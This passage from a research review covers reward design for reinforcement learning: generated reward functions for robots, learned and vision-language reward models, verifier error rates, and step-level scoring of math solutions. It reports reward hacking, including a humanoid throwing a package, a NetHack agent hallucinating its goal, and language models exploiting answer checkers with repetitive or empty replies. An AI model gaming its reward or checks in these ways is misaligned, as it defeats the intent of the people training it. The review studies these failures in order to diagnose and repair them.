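| Model's first attempt | 2,190 ± 405 | 485 ± 101 |
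| Refined with the flooding rule | 2,040 ± 685 | 525 ± 161 |
| Refined with the return-trend rule | 2,215 ± 485 | 472 ± 112 |
| Written and tuned by people | 2,287 ± 497 | 462 ± 163 |

The false alarms are certain, but the scores do not show that they did any harm. On Hopper, the functions refined under constant false warnings had the highest average in the table. On HalfCheetah, they scored 150 points lower than first attempts, only about 0.6 times the standard error of the difference. Replacing the rule changed the average by less than one standard error on either task. The return-trend results also come from six runs instead of ten. Because the rule and the prompt changed together, the experiment could not have shown which one caused an improvement.

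### Hopper agents that needed more training

Refinement uses up to 600 episodes on probe runs before the final 1,000 episodes of training, so Wang and colleagues also trained Hopper agents on the default reward for 1,600 episodes. Those agents averaged 882 points, compared with 525 and 472 for refinement with the same total budget. The extra 600 episodes nearly doubled the default-reward score, while no change to the reward function raised it by more than 72 points.

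A robot that stood still without falling would collect about 1,000 points, so even the agents trained for longer did worse on average than a robot that never moved. An agent that earns 453 points while hopping at a metre per second stays up for about 227 steps, or less than two seconds. Because all of these agents were still learning not to fall, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a reward function would eventually favour standing over hopping, which is the form that flooding would most likely take in Hopper.

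When the training budget is counted in episodes, an agent that stays upright longer gets more data to learn from, because each episode has more steps. A reward that emphasises balance could therefore help simply by lengthening the early episodes.

Shaping helped in a continuous-control task with a goal. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, agents succeeded in 65.0% of episodes with the default reward and 77.0% with the model's first attempt, a statistically significant gain. The refined version led to 73.7% success. In FetchReach, a similar task with a seven-jointed arm, the default reward led to 6.5% success, first attempts to 7.5% and refined functions to 12.8%. The gain from refinement over the default reward was also significant, although agents still failed in most episodes.

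The success-based rules are at least meaningful in these two tasks, because the software can detect whether the arm reached the target. This suggests that a designer choosing a diagnostic rule should check whether the task has a success event before considering its domain.

### How much the choice of reward function matters

A poor result can be due to the reward function or to luck in training. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the test mentioned earlier, which pairs five generated functions with five training seeds, on Reacher and Hopper as well as on DoorKey and KeyCorridor. The calculation starts from the average result for each function across the five seeds. These averages would differ somewhat even if all the functions were equally good, because training is noisy, so the estimate subtracts the noise:

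variance due to the function = (MS_function − MS_error) ÷ 5.

MS_function is five times the variance of the five averages. MS_error measures how far individual results depart from the values predicted by their function's and seed's averages. The same formula with seeds in place of functions gives the variance due to the seed. The remaining variance is the residual, which includes cases where a particular function suits a particular seed.

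| Task | Due to the function (95% interval) | Due to the seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100%) | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90%) | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70%) | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63%) | 30% | 63% |

On DoorKey, a single training run shows fairly reliably whether a reward function is good. On Hopper, if the estimates are accurate, a researcher would have to average about 13 runs per function for the real differences between functions to be as large as the remaining noise. The refinement procedure gives each function one short probe run, so on Hopper the model is mostly responding to chance differences between runs.

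The intervals are too wide to support a general claim about domains. DoorKey's interval does not overlap with Hopper's, so those two tasks probably differ. But KeyCorridor's interval covers nearly the whole range, including all of Hopper's, and each domain has only two tasks. An earlier analysis, which varied the reward function and the seed separately, attributed 440% of Hopper's variance to training luck, an impossible share that shows how unstable such estimates can be.

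This pattern is the revised study's "domain split", and it is independent of the first version's claim about types of failure. The variance study measures how much the functions differ in their results, so their share of the variance would be low if all five Hopper functions were sound, or if all five were flooded to the same degree. The share also depends on the noise. If the functions' average scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, they account for 96% of the variance when the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and for 7% when it has a standard deviation of 178.

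The study weakens any audit that judges continuous-control rewards by their training results. If most of the variation in results on Hopper is unrelated to the reward function, an auditor who searches the code for a flaw after a bad run will often blame a harmless term. In a dense reward, auditors are most likely to suspect the per-step terms, so they would overcount cases of flooding.

Coding errors were also common in the locomotion tasks. When Wang and colleagues had the model write three reward functions and keep the best, only five of ten HalfCheetah runs and four of ten Hopper runs produced results, because the code in the others failed validation. The same method produced results for all ten runs on the grid worlds. Failing validation is a simpler problem than misreading the task, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that interface problems occur mainly in event-based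 tasks.

### Eureka and the fixed success bonus

Most later work on generated rewards for robots builds on Eureka, which Ma and colleagues released in 2023. Before Eureka's language model revises the best function of a batch, the software reports how the value of each reward term changed during training. The instructions that accompany these figures, which later systems reuse, mostly concern magnitude:

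- if the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the whole function;
- if a term barely changes during training, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it;
- if one term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

The last instruction is a rough defence against flooding, and the second can catch a term that never activates. None of the three instructions addresses whether a term measures the right thing.

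Eureka also added a fixed success bonus to each reward function the model wrote. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang et al., 2025) identified this as a problem because generated rewards vary so much in scale. A bonus of 1 equals 100 steps of shaping reward if the model's own terms give 0.01 per step, but only a tenth of one step if they give 10.

The task was to make a four-fingered robot hand rotate an object about a chosen axis without resting it on the palm. Each time the object reaches a target angle, the environment sets a new target, and the episode continues for up to 600 steps, or 30 seconds. The agent can therefore keep collecting other rewards after it reaches a target. But turning the object risks dropping it, which ends the episode, so an agent that receives a large reward at each step for a steady grip has an incentive not to turn it.

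Field and colleagues gave the language model the success bonus and a penalty for early failure as variables, which it could multiply by any number in its own code. They did not reveal the conditions for success or failure. Separately, they gave it a complete list of the environment's variables and their types. The environment had more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples, and models often misused them. They tested both changes on five language models from 2024 and early 2025, with 100 reward functions for each combination. The table shows how often agents scored above 1, where the score counts the targets reached in an episode:

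| Information given | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Eureka prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| List of variables | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adjustable bonus and penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Both | 84% | 28% | 31% | 10% | 16% |

In this continuous control task, no model succeeded unless it could set the scale of the bonus and penalty, and three of the five also needed the list of variables. The comparison does not isolate scale perfectly, because the code can also use the variables to detect success or failure, and Eureka's original formula had no failure penalty.

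With both changes, the best generated rewards outperformed a carefully tuned human one. In simulation, the best agent for each model completed 5.26 to 5.48 full rotations per episode, compared with 4.92 for the human reward, although these agents dropped the object sooner. On a real hand, Field and colleagues measured 1.37 rotations with DeepSeek-R1's reward and 0.99 with the human one. The generated functions used 5 to 12 variables, while the human function used 66. Their correlation with the human reward was only 0.30 to 0.47, so disagreement with an expert's reward function is not in itself evidence of a fault.

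### What tuning the numbers cannot repair

Partway through the search, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reward function that multiplied the success bonus by 35 whenever the function's own test for success was met. In the training log, the bonus averaged 2.01 points per step, about as much as the other positive terms combined. Without the multiplier, it would have been a small fraction of the total.

The same function contains a mistake that no change of scale would fix. One term is meant to reward a stable grip. The code takes four numbers, one per fingertip, each 1 if that fingertip is touching the object and 0 if it isn't, and gives more reward the less they vary. But it compares the fingertips with one another at a single moment, not each fingertip with itself over time. Four fingertips touching count as perfectly stable, and so do none. A second term pays most when exactly two fingertips are touching.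 Apart from some small penalties, the two terms give these rewards per step:

| Fingertips touching | "Stability" term | Contact-count term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

The two terms conflict. The total reward is highest with two fingertips on the object, so a hand holding it with four has to lift two, and the reward drops to 0.24 when three are touching. The logged averages imply two contacts on roughly 13% of steps and either four or none on about 45%, which fits an agent that seldom moved from four contacts to two. By the rescaling test, this is a semantic misunderstanding, because a smaller weight on the stability term would reduce the drop at three contacts, but the term would still reward no contacts as much as four.

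The training feedback also contained an error. The function gives a bonus of up to 0.5 per step when the object moves slowly, but logs it with a minus sign as "velocity_penalty". When the model revised the code, it therefore read that the agent was losing 0.49 points per step, when the agent was gaining them. A model that followed Eureka's advice to shrink an oversized penalty would have reduced this bonus instead.

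In two other systems from 2025, R* and the Uncertainty-Aware Reward Design Process, a language model chooses the reward terms and a separate procedure tunes their weights. This helps with faults of magnitude, since language models are not especially good at guessing that a bonus needs a factor of 35. Tuning cannot fix a term that measures the wrong thing, such as one that compares fingertips when it should measure stability over time. At best, it would push the weight of such a term towards zero, leaving the agent with no guidance on that part of the task.

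### Delivering a package by throwing it

The thrown package from the previous section comes from a task in which Lee and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. With a reward function from their version of Eureka, the robot delivered the package in 95% of episodes, but by kicking or throwing it.

The benchmark's success test measures only where the package ends up, so it could not reveal the problem. Eureka's feedback could not reveal it either, since it consists of the success rate and the average, minimum and maximum of each reward term. This is a semantic misunderstanding in the terms used here, because the reward function encouraged moving the package but left out how the robot was supposed to move it. The prompt may have contributed, as it included an instruction to maximise "the likelihood of task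 success" and pointed the model to the success condition in the environment's code.

The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues built to address this, adds a vision-language model, one that can interpret images as well as text. Each search runs for five rounds:

1. The model, GPT-5, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes four or eight candidate reward functions with a term for each subtask.
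2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent with each candidate.
3. The model looks at images from three attempts by each agent. It gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
4. The candidate with the highest average score goes forward. The model may reword one subtask, and it then revises the reward code to address the failures it saw.

In one round, the robot pushed the package by leaning on it with its torso. The reward already had a term for hand contact, but the terms for moving the package forward outweighed it. The model rated each hand's contact between 0 and 1 and multiplied the reward for forward movement by the lower rating. If the left hand is rated 0.9 and the right 0.1, the robot receives a tenth of the forward reward. Averaging the two ratings would have given it half. The model also gave hand contact more weight, so the repair changed both the meaning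 of a term and the terms' relative sizes.

The instruction, however, never mentions hands. A robot that leans on a package still meets it, because the robot is standing behind the package, maintaining contact and pushing. GPT-5 added the requirement when it wrote the subtasks. A person may well want this, but a system that fills gaps in an instruction can fill them wrongly, and every later round would then train the robot towards the model's version of the task.

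To evaluate the results, Lee and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4.1, watch videos of the trained robots and rate from 1 to 5 how well they followed the instruction. They report the ratings as alignment scores between 0 and 1. These are the results for the four humanoid tasks:

| Task | Reward Design Agent: alignment | Success | Eureka: alignment | Success | Human reward: alignment | Success |
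|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 67% | 0.79 | 80% | 0.42 | 20% |
| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 100% | 0.29 | 95% | 0.04 | 0% |
| Open a door and leave | 0.17 | 0% | 0.29 | 0% | 0.17 | 0% |
| Basketball shot | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 | 33% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Average | 0.70 | 42% | 0.47 | 52% | 0.16 | 5% |

The package result supports the main claim. Two reward functions with nearly the same success rate led to very different behaviour, and the one refined with visual feedback followed the instruction more closely.

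The basketball result casts doubt on GPT-4.1 as a judge. It gave a perfect alignment score to robots that never got the ball into the basket, although it was told to reserve the top rating for videos in which the robot achieves every goal. Lee and colleagues mention elsewhere that the rewards for catching the ball kept these robots from learning to throw it. Without the basketball task, the Reward Design Agent's average alignment falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and Eureka's from 0.47 to 0.46, which shrinks the gap from 0.23 to 0.14.

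No people rated the videos, so the size of the improvement depends on one model's judgement. The comparison may also favour the Reward Design Agent, because its search selects for a similar model's approval. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as judge instead of GPT-5 to limit this bias, but both models come from the same developer and could overlook the same flaws. Their description of the scale is also inconsistent with their results. They say they divided each rating by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but they report scores as low as 0.

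A separate test suggests that the visual feedback did most of the work. It used the package task and a task in which a robot arm plugs in a charger, and it added parts of the system to Eureka one at a time:

| System | Average alignment | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 50% |
| With training resumed from the best earlier agent | 0.35 | 55% |
| With visual analysis as well | 0.82 | 83% |
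| With subtasks as well (the full system) | 0.84 | 100% |

The gain from the last step, adding subtasks, is doubtful. In the task-by-task results, the full system succeeded in 100% of package deliveries but only 67% of charger insertions, an average of 83%, the same as without subtasks. Visual analysis raised both measures by far more than any such discrepancy.

On 12 shorter tasks with a robot arm, the two systems had similar average alignment scores, 0.95 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.87 for Eureka. On one task, both systems' rewards taught the arm to stand a peg upright in every episode, but Eureka's scored only 0.46 for alignment. Eureka had higher success and alignment scores on two other tasks, stacking a cube and inserting a peg into a hole.

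The thrown package supports the earlier warning about auditing only poorly performing reward functions. This function had a 95% success rate, so such an audit would have missed the misreading.

The prompts for both systems also called for a "large, one-time terminal reward" without specifying its size. The humanoid agents trained with a discount factor of 0.98, so reward terms that give 1 point per step have a discounted total of up to 50 points for an agent that never finishes. If success ends the episode, the break-even condition requires its reward to exceed that total. In the robot-arm tasks, where the discount factor was 0.95, the threshold is 20 points.

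### Ranking attempts before training

Training an agent to find out whether its reward function is faulty can take a lot of computation. A full search by the Reward Design Agent takes 240 to 360 hours of GPU time for one humanoid task. CARD, a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues, includes a check that needs less, called trajectory preference evaluation. It applies the reward function to trajectories, which are records of individual attempts at a task, and tests whether good ones receive a higher total reward than bad ones. If they don't, the language model can revise the reward code before any training takes place. Knox and colleagues' comparison of a crashed car with a parked one, described earlier, works the same way.

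DoorKey illustrates which faults such a check can find. With the bonus of 0.02 for every forward move, a failed attempt of 640 random actions includes about 91 forward moves and earns about 1.8 points without discounting. A direct success in 18 steps earns at most 1.3, so the check exposes the fault. At γ = 0.99, however, the random failure earns only about 0.3 and the success at least 0.8, so the reward function passes the check. The check would still catch the fault if the recordings included an agent that pushed against a wall for the whole episode, which earns 2 points even with discounting.

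The recordings therefore have to contain the behaviour that the reward wrongly favours. This makes flooding hard to catch, because the worst behaviour often appears only after an agent has trained on the faulty reward. Recordings of agents from earlier failed rounds would help, since those agents may already have found a similar exploit.

A ranking check also misses most cases of weak shaping. If picking up the key adds 0.001, successful attempts still score higher than failed ones because of the goal reward, so the check does not detect that the bonus is too small to guide learning. It misses a bonus that depends on a nonexistent "door_opened" field for the same reason.

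Semantic misunderstandings are a better target. Suppose a Hopper reward for torso height is tested on two robots, one that stands still until time runs out and one that hops several metres and then falls. The standing robot earns more, so the reward ranks the two in the wrong order. But Hopper has no success event, so someone must first decide that distance travelled makes an attempt good, which requires the understanding of the task that the writer of the reward function lacked.

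When success is recorded, researchers can also measure how strongly a reward correlates with it. In a 2026 student project, one generated reward for a sliding task had a correlation of only 0.28 with success, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in success. A correlation that low is a reason to inspect the reward code, but it doesn't identify the fault. A useful dense reward also distinguishes near misses from hopeless failures, which lowers its correlation with a yes-or-no outcome.

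Neither measure would have flagged the thrown package if the labels had come from the benchmark's success test. The test would have labeled every successful throw as good, and the reward would have ranked those throws above the failures, as the check requires. The measures could have caught the fault only if the recordings had included a throw that someone had marked as worse than a push.

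## Experiments with learned reward functions

The code for the robot hand's reward contains a line that compares the fingertips with one another. A reward function learned from data has no such line to read, because a neural network computes the reward from weights set by training. Researchers can still read the formula that turns the network's output into a reward, count how often an agent collects that reward, and look for recordings that the network scores wrongly.

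### A survival bonus that nobody wrote

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert whose reward function is unknown. A classifier compares the expert's recorded steps with the agent's own and estimates D, the probability that a given step came from the expert. The agent earns more for steps with a higher D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the formula for converting D into a reward can matter more than anything the classifier has learned. Two formulas are common:

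- r = −log(1 − D), which is always positive;
- r = log D, which is always negative.

Both increase with D, so both favour expert-like steps. But once an episode ends, the agent receives nothing more, which is worse than a positive reward and better than a negative one. The effect is clearest with an untrained classifier that gives D = 0.5 for every step:

| Formula | Each step | Episode of 20 steps | Episode of 1,000 steps |
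|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 14 | 693 |
| log D | −0.69 | −14 | −693 |

The agent does best by staying alive under the positive formula and by ending the episode quickly under the negative one. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with the positive formula and a classifier whose output was fixed at 0.5. Without any information about the expert, the agent reached about 1,000 points per episode, a third of the expert's score. It scored higher than an agent trained directly on the expert's recorded actions. A robot that stands still also gets about 1,000 points, so the agent may have learned little more than how to stay upright.

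The same formula failed in tasks that the agent should finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to touch a block or push one block next to another. The classifier learned from 600 human demonstrations, but the agent completely failed to imitate them.

Kostrikov and colleagues explain the failure with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A fully trained classifier gives D = 1/2 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for moving to the goal and 0 for going back, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the detour has a return of 2.44. The detour has the higher return unless the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 falls below about 0.022, which is a version of the break-even condition for a two-step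 loop.

This is flooding, even though the reward has no added bonus. Rescaling can't fix it, because the reward has only one term. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it has a similar problem early in training. The classifier easily recognises an untrained agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues instead added an extra state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The classifier learns a reward, r_end, for this state too, so finishing earns the agent an additional γr_end ÷ (1 − γ). With r_end = 0.69 and γ = 0.99, that is about 69 points, the same as the agent would have earned by continuing at 0.69 per step. With the extra state, the agent quickly learned both arm tasks.

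*Addressing reward bias* notes that this repair does not distinguish between different ways of ending an episode. In LavaGap, for example, the agent would get the same reward from the extra state after stepping into the lava as after reaching the goal. The agents in that study also needed more data to learn. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that someone has to modify each environment to include the extra state.

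### Vision-language models as judges of robots

A vision-language model can watch a video of a robot doing a task and judge how well the robot did. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. Each model read the task description, watched the video and gave a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Two of the models were their own, and the others were available by the end of 2025.

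Their larger model, with eight billion parameters, was wrong by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. The larger model's average error ranged from 0.10 on one collection of recordings to 1.39 on another.

GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, but its score may be inflated because it was also used to filter the examples, and the people who checked the labels saw its reasoning. It came only fifth on the largest collection, which consists of real attempts scored by people.

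Lee and colleagues then used two of the models to train a real robot arm. The arm received one score at the end of each attempt, and they tested each resulting policy in 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

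Gemini made simple mistakes on these tasks. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slipped past the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but only 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave 5 to an attempt that apparently ended with the robot still holding the monkey above the towel.

Lee and colleagues also asked Gemini to describe the videos. Its description of the failed attempt included the gripper closing around the handle, and its description of the successful attempt ended before the drawer moved. These answers came from a separate request, so they may not explain the scores, but they suggest that the model described a typical sequence of events instead of what happened. Scoring an approach to the handle as an open drawer would be a semantic misunderstanding in a written reward, and here the same error occurred in continuous control.

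### False positives and false negatives

Scoring the closed drawer as a success is a false positive, and scoring the open drawer as a near-failure is a false negative. False negatives resemble weak shaping because they make the reward for real success rarer or smaller, whereas false positives reward the wrong behaviour.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the effects of false positive and false negative rewards on a robot arm that had to move its tip to a target. They used the same learning algorithm throughout, but gave each negative reward a fixed chance of becoming positive in one set of runs and each positive reward a fixed chance of becoming negative in the other. The agent still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased. They published these results as learning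 curves, without a table of final scores.

They argue that a false positive encourages the agent to return to the wrong state. However, random flips do not favour any particular wrong state, so the rarity of success may be a better explanation. If an untrained arm is at the target on 1% of steps, a false-positive rate of 10% produces about ten false rewards for every true one. A false-negative rate of 90% removes nine out of ten true rewards, but all the remaining rewards are correct.

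Results are less consistent for language models, which usually receive one reward per answer. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model started at about 12.8% accuracy. Training raised this to 15.98% with a checker that rejected 70% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, and to 14.64% with a checker that accepted 70% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones. False negatives therefore did less harm than false positives, but the difference was small.

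*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 25 combinations of error rates, nearly all with a single run. With 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, the best average score on software tests was 0.896, compared with 0.878 when the rates were swapped. Across the ten pairs with swapped rates, the version with more false negatives did better in six, worse in three, and equally well in one. The paper concludes that these differences do not establish a general preference for either type of error.

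Simple arithmetic explains why random errors can do so little damage here. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate p and rejects correct ones at rate q, the expected reward is

p + (1 − p − q) × (probability of a correct answer).

As long as the error rates p and q add up to less than 1, the model earns more reward by being correct more often. Errors weaken the reward signal but don't change the best policy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) derives the case in which the two rates are equal. When p + q exceeds 1, the signal reverses. *Rate or Fate?* tested p + q = 1.1, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

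Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the agent can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. A stricter version accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it kept pushing the model in one direction. With both versions, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% during training.

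*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied models that judge their own answers. For the same total amount of error, errors that depended on the model's own behaviour did much more harm than independent ones, and excessive rewards did much more harm than missing ones.

These findings qualify one RoboReward result. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robots trained with it. Their accuracy measure penalizes a failure scored as 5 and a success scored as 1 equally. It also uses recordings made before training, when the agent has not yet learned to exploit the model's errors.

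The errors in some vision-language rewards follow a pattern. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied rewards based on the similarity between a video and an instruction. The scores stayed high even when the researchers put "do not" in front of the instruction or reversed the order of two subtasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned the easiest rewarded actions, such as moving in a particular direction, and neglected harder ones that needed precise timing. Across the study's game and grid-world tasks, these rewards often worked less well than a bonus for novelty.

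Agents do not always exploit learned reward functions, at least in short training runs. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) found that true and learned rewards rose together, with no reward hacking within its training budget.

### Scoring every moment of an attempt

RoboReward gives one score per attempt, so a robot cannot collect it repeatedly, but the score does not show which actions helped. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score progress between 0 and 1 throughout an attempt. Much of the training data came from a simulator in which they made robots collide with objects, miss their grip or drop what they were carrying. In these recordings, the score rises until the mishap and then falls.

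On test recordings, the model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.230 for the larger RoboReward model, which had not been trained on these labels. Without failed attempts in the training data, the error rose to 0.131. On a real robot arm, adding the scores to an existing reward raised success from six to eight out of ten attempts at stacking cups, and from four to seven out of ten at putting a ball in a basket. With so few attempts, either gain could be due to chance.

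Rewarding the level of progress at every step risks the mistake Marklund and colleagues described, in which an agent stays in a promising state instead of moving to the goal. For example, a robot could keep earning a high score by holding the ball just above the basket. Fang and colleagues reduced this risk by how they combined the scores with the task reward.

In simulation, the model gave a score every five steps, which the researchers multiplied by five and divided by the maximum number of steps. An episode's scores therefore add up to at most 1, the same as the reward for success. If success ends the episode, an agent that never finishes the task cannot earn more than one that does, but without discounting, an agent can still earn more by delaying success.

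On the real arm, the reward at each decision was the score minus 1, which is never positive. The robot therefore receives a penalty for waiting, but the penalty shrinks as it approaches the goal, from 0.8 per decision at a score of 0.2 to 0.05 at a score of 0.95. Rewarding changes in the score, with the discount correction, would be potential-based and would remove the incentive to wait.

### Scoring every step of a solution

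Language models solve mathematics problems in written steps, and a second model can score each step. Reinforcement learning normally adds up such scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared this with PURE, a method that judges a solution by its weakest step:

- summed value = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ;
- minimum value = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

One of their examples is a wrong solution with nine steps. The returns they print imply these scores:

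0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32.

The first three steps only plan the solution. All nine scores add up to 2.54, but the first three add up to 2.71, so the model would earn more reward by stopping after the plan. Summing the scores also makes the planning steps more likely after a failed attempt, because each has a positive return. Under the minimum rule, the solution is worth −0.70, and training discourages every step up to and including the worst one.

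In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), then adds the results as usual. With PURE's setting of T = 0.1, the example comes to −0.66 because most of the weight falls on the lowest score.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
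| Sum of step scores | About 30% after 80 updates |
| Correctness of the final answer | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score | 48.3% |
| Minimum step score, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Cheng and colleagues report 49.3% for the minimum rule alone, but the five benchmark scores they list average 48.3%, the same as for rewarding correct final answers. However, training with step scores reached the same accuracy on one benchmark with about 30% as many updates. Nearly all the advantage of the combined reward came from one small benchmark, where it scored 82.5% compared with 60% for the other two rewards. With two other starting models, the combined reward beat final-answer rewards by 2.7 and 3.8 points.

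Adding up step scores works like a per-step bonus in a grid world. Cheng and colleagues used no discounting in their example, so any step with a positive score raises the total, just as every forward move added 0.02 in DoorKey. The minimum rule removes this incentive because repeating a good step adds nothing. The robot-safety reward worked in much the same way, since it counted only the highest risk in an attempt.

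The minimum rule would not help in DoorKey, though. Most steps there earn zero reward even in a successful episode, so the minimum would be zero whether or not the agent reached the goal. The rule suits mathematics because one wrong step can invalidate a whole solution.

The minimum rule also introduces the opposite bias, toward stopping early, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Training with this rule alone failed after about 270 updates, when the language model began to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scoring model, which gives these replies a high score because it scores each step without information about whether more will follow.

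Using known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure, but not others. In another run, with the step scores doubled, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. When Cheng and colleagues gave repetitive solutions no reward, the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find a similar pattern across other work. Reward models that score each step are often better at choosing among several solutions, but their advantage is less clear when they supply rewards during training.

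### The agent that hallucinated its goal

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained a reward function for NetHack, a dungeon game that describes some events in short messages, such as "The door opens." They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages and asked which suggested more progress. They then trained a small network to predict Llama 2's choices and used the network's scores as rewards.

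In one task, the environment also gave 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Earlier methods had made no real progress on this task without human demonstrations. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, but it almost never went below the first level.

The agent had found a way to see the Oracle without going there. It waited until it met a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse. This made the agent hallucinate, so monsters appeared to it as other creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

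This is a semantic misunderstanding in an event-based game, but the mistake was in the environment's success check, not in the learned reward. The check tested whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so changing the 50-point reward would not have fixed the mistake. The learned reward made the exploit reachable by teaching the agent to survive for thousands of turns, and an agent trained only on the 50 points never found it.

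The faulty check was ordinary code, so Klissarov and colleagues could correct it by requiring that the agent not be hallucinating. The agent still solved the corrected task, though less often. With the original check, rewording Llama 2's instructions alone made the agent go down and look for the real Oracle. The new wording meant almost the same thing, so nobody could have predicted the change in behavior from reading it.

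Motif also needed protection against flooding. Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for each message by N³, where N is the number of times that message had appeared in the episode. The second appearance earns an eighth of the original reward and the third a twenty-seventh, so the total stays below 1.21 times the first reward however often the message repeats. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops, seeking out weapons and armour that its actions did not let it use.

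A learned reward can also include something that a hand-written reward leaves out. Agents trained on the game's score killed their own pet in 99.4% of games because doing so earned points, while agents trained on Motif's reward did so in 33.4% of games and still achieved higher scores.

### Repairs without code to edit

Repairs that limit repetition in hand-written reward functions also work well in learned ones. Dividing by a count, giving one score at the end or capping the total doesn't require knowing what the network has learned. Potential-based shaping also works, because the theorem allows any fixed potential, including one that a network computes.

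Misreadings are harder to repair, because nobody can correct a single condition inside a network. One option is to add training examples of the mistake. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions or cutting the videos short. These examples reduced the average error of their smaller model from 1.45 to 0.85, but did not help on the collection of real attempts that people had scored, where the error was 0.80 without them and 0.81 with them.

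Another option is to require more confidence before giving a reward. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model that answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives in a sample of 40 attempts. A threshold like this still rewards failed attempts that the model confidently judges successful.

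Learned reward models can also give equally correct answers different scores. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared scores for answers to a question asking for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. One reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both had won titles that year. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who had not. An agent trained with such a model can learn to optimize for these meaningless differences in score.

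Viswanathan and colleagues estimate a reward model's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. They then give the same reward to answers whose scores are too close to separate reliably. In tests on instruction-following and mathematics, this was never significantly worse than using the original scores and was often better. The method needs no retraining, but it can't put Farah above Sock if the reward model is confident in the wrong order.

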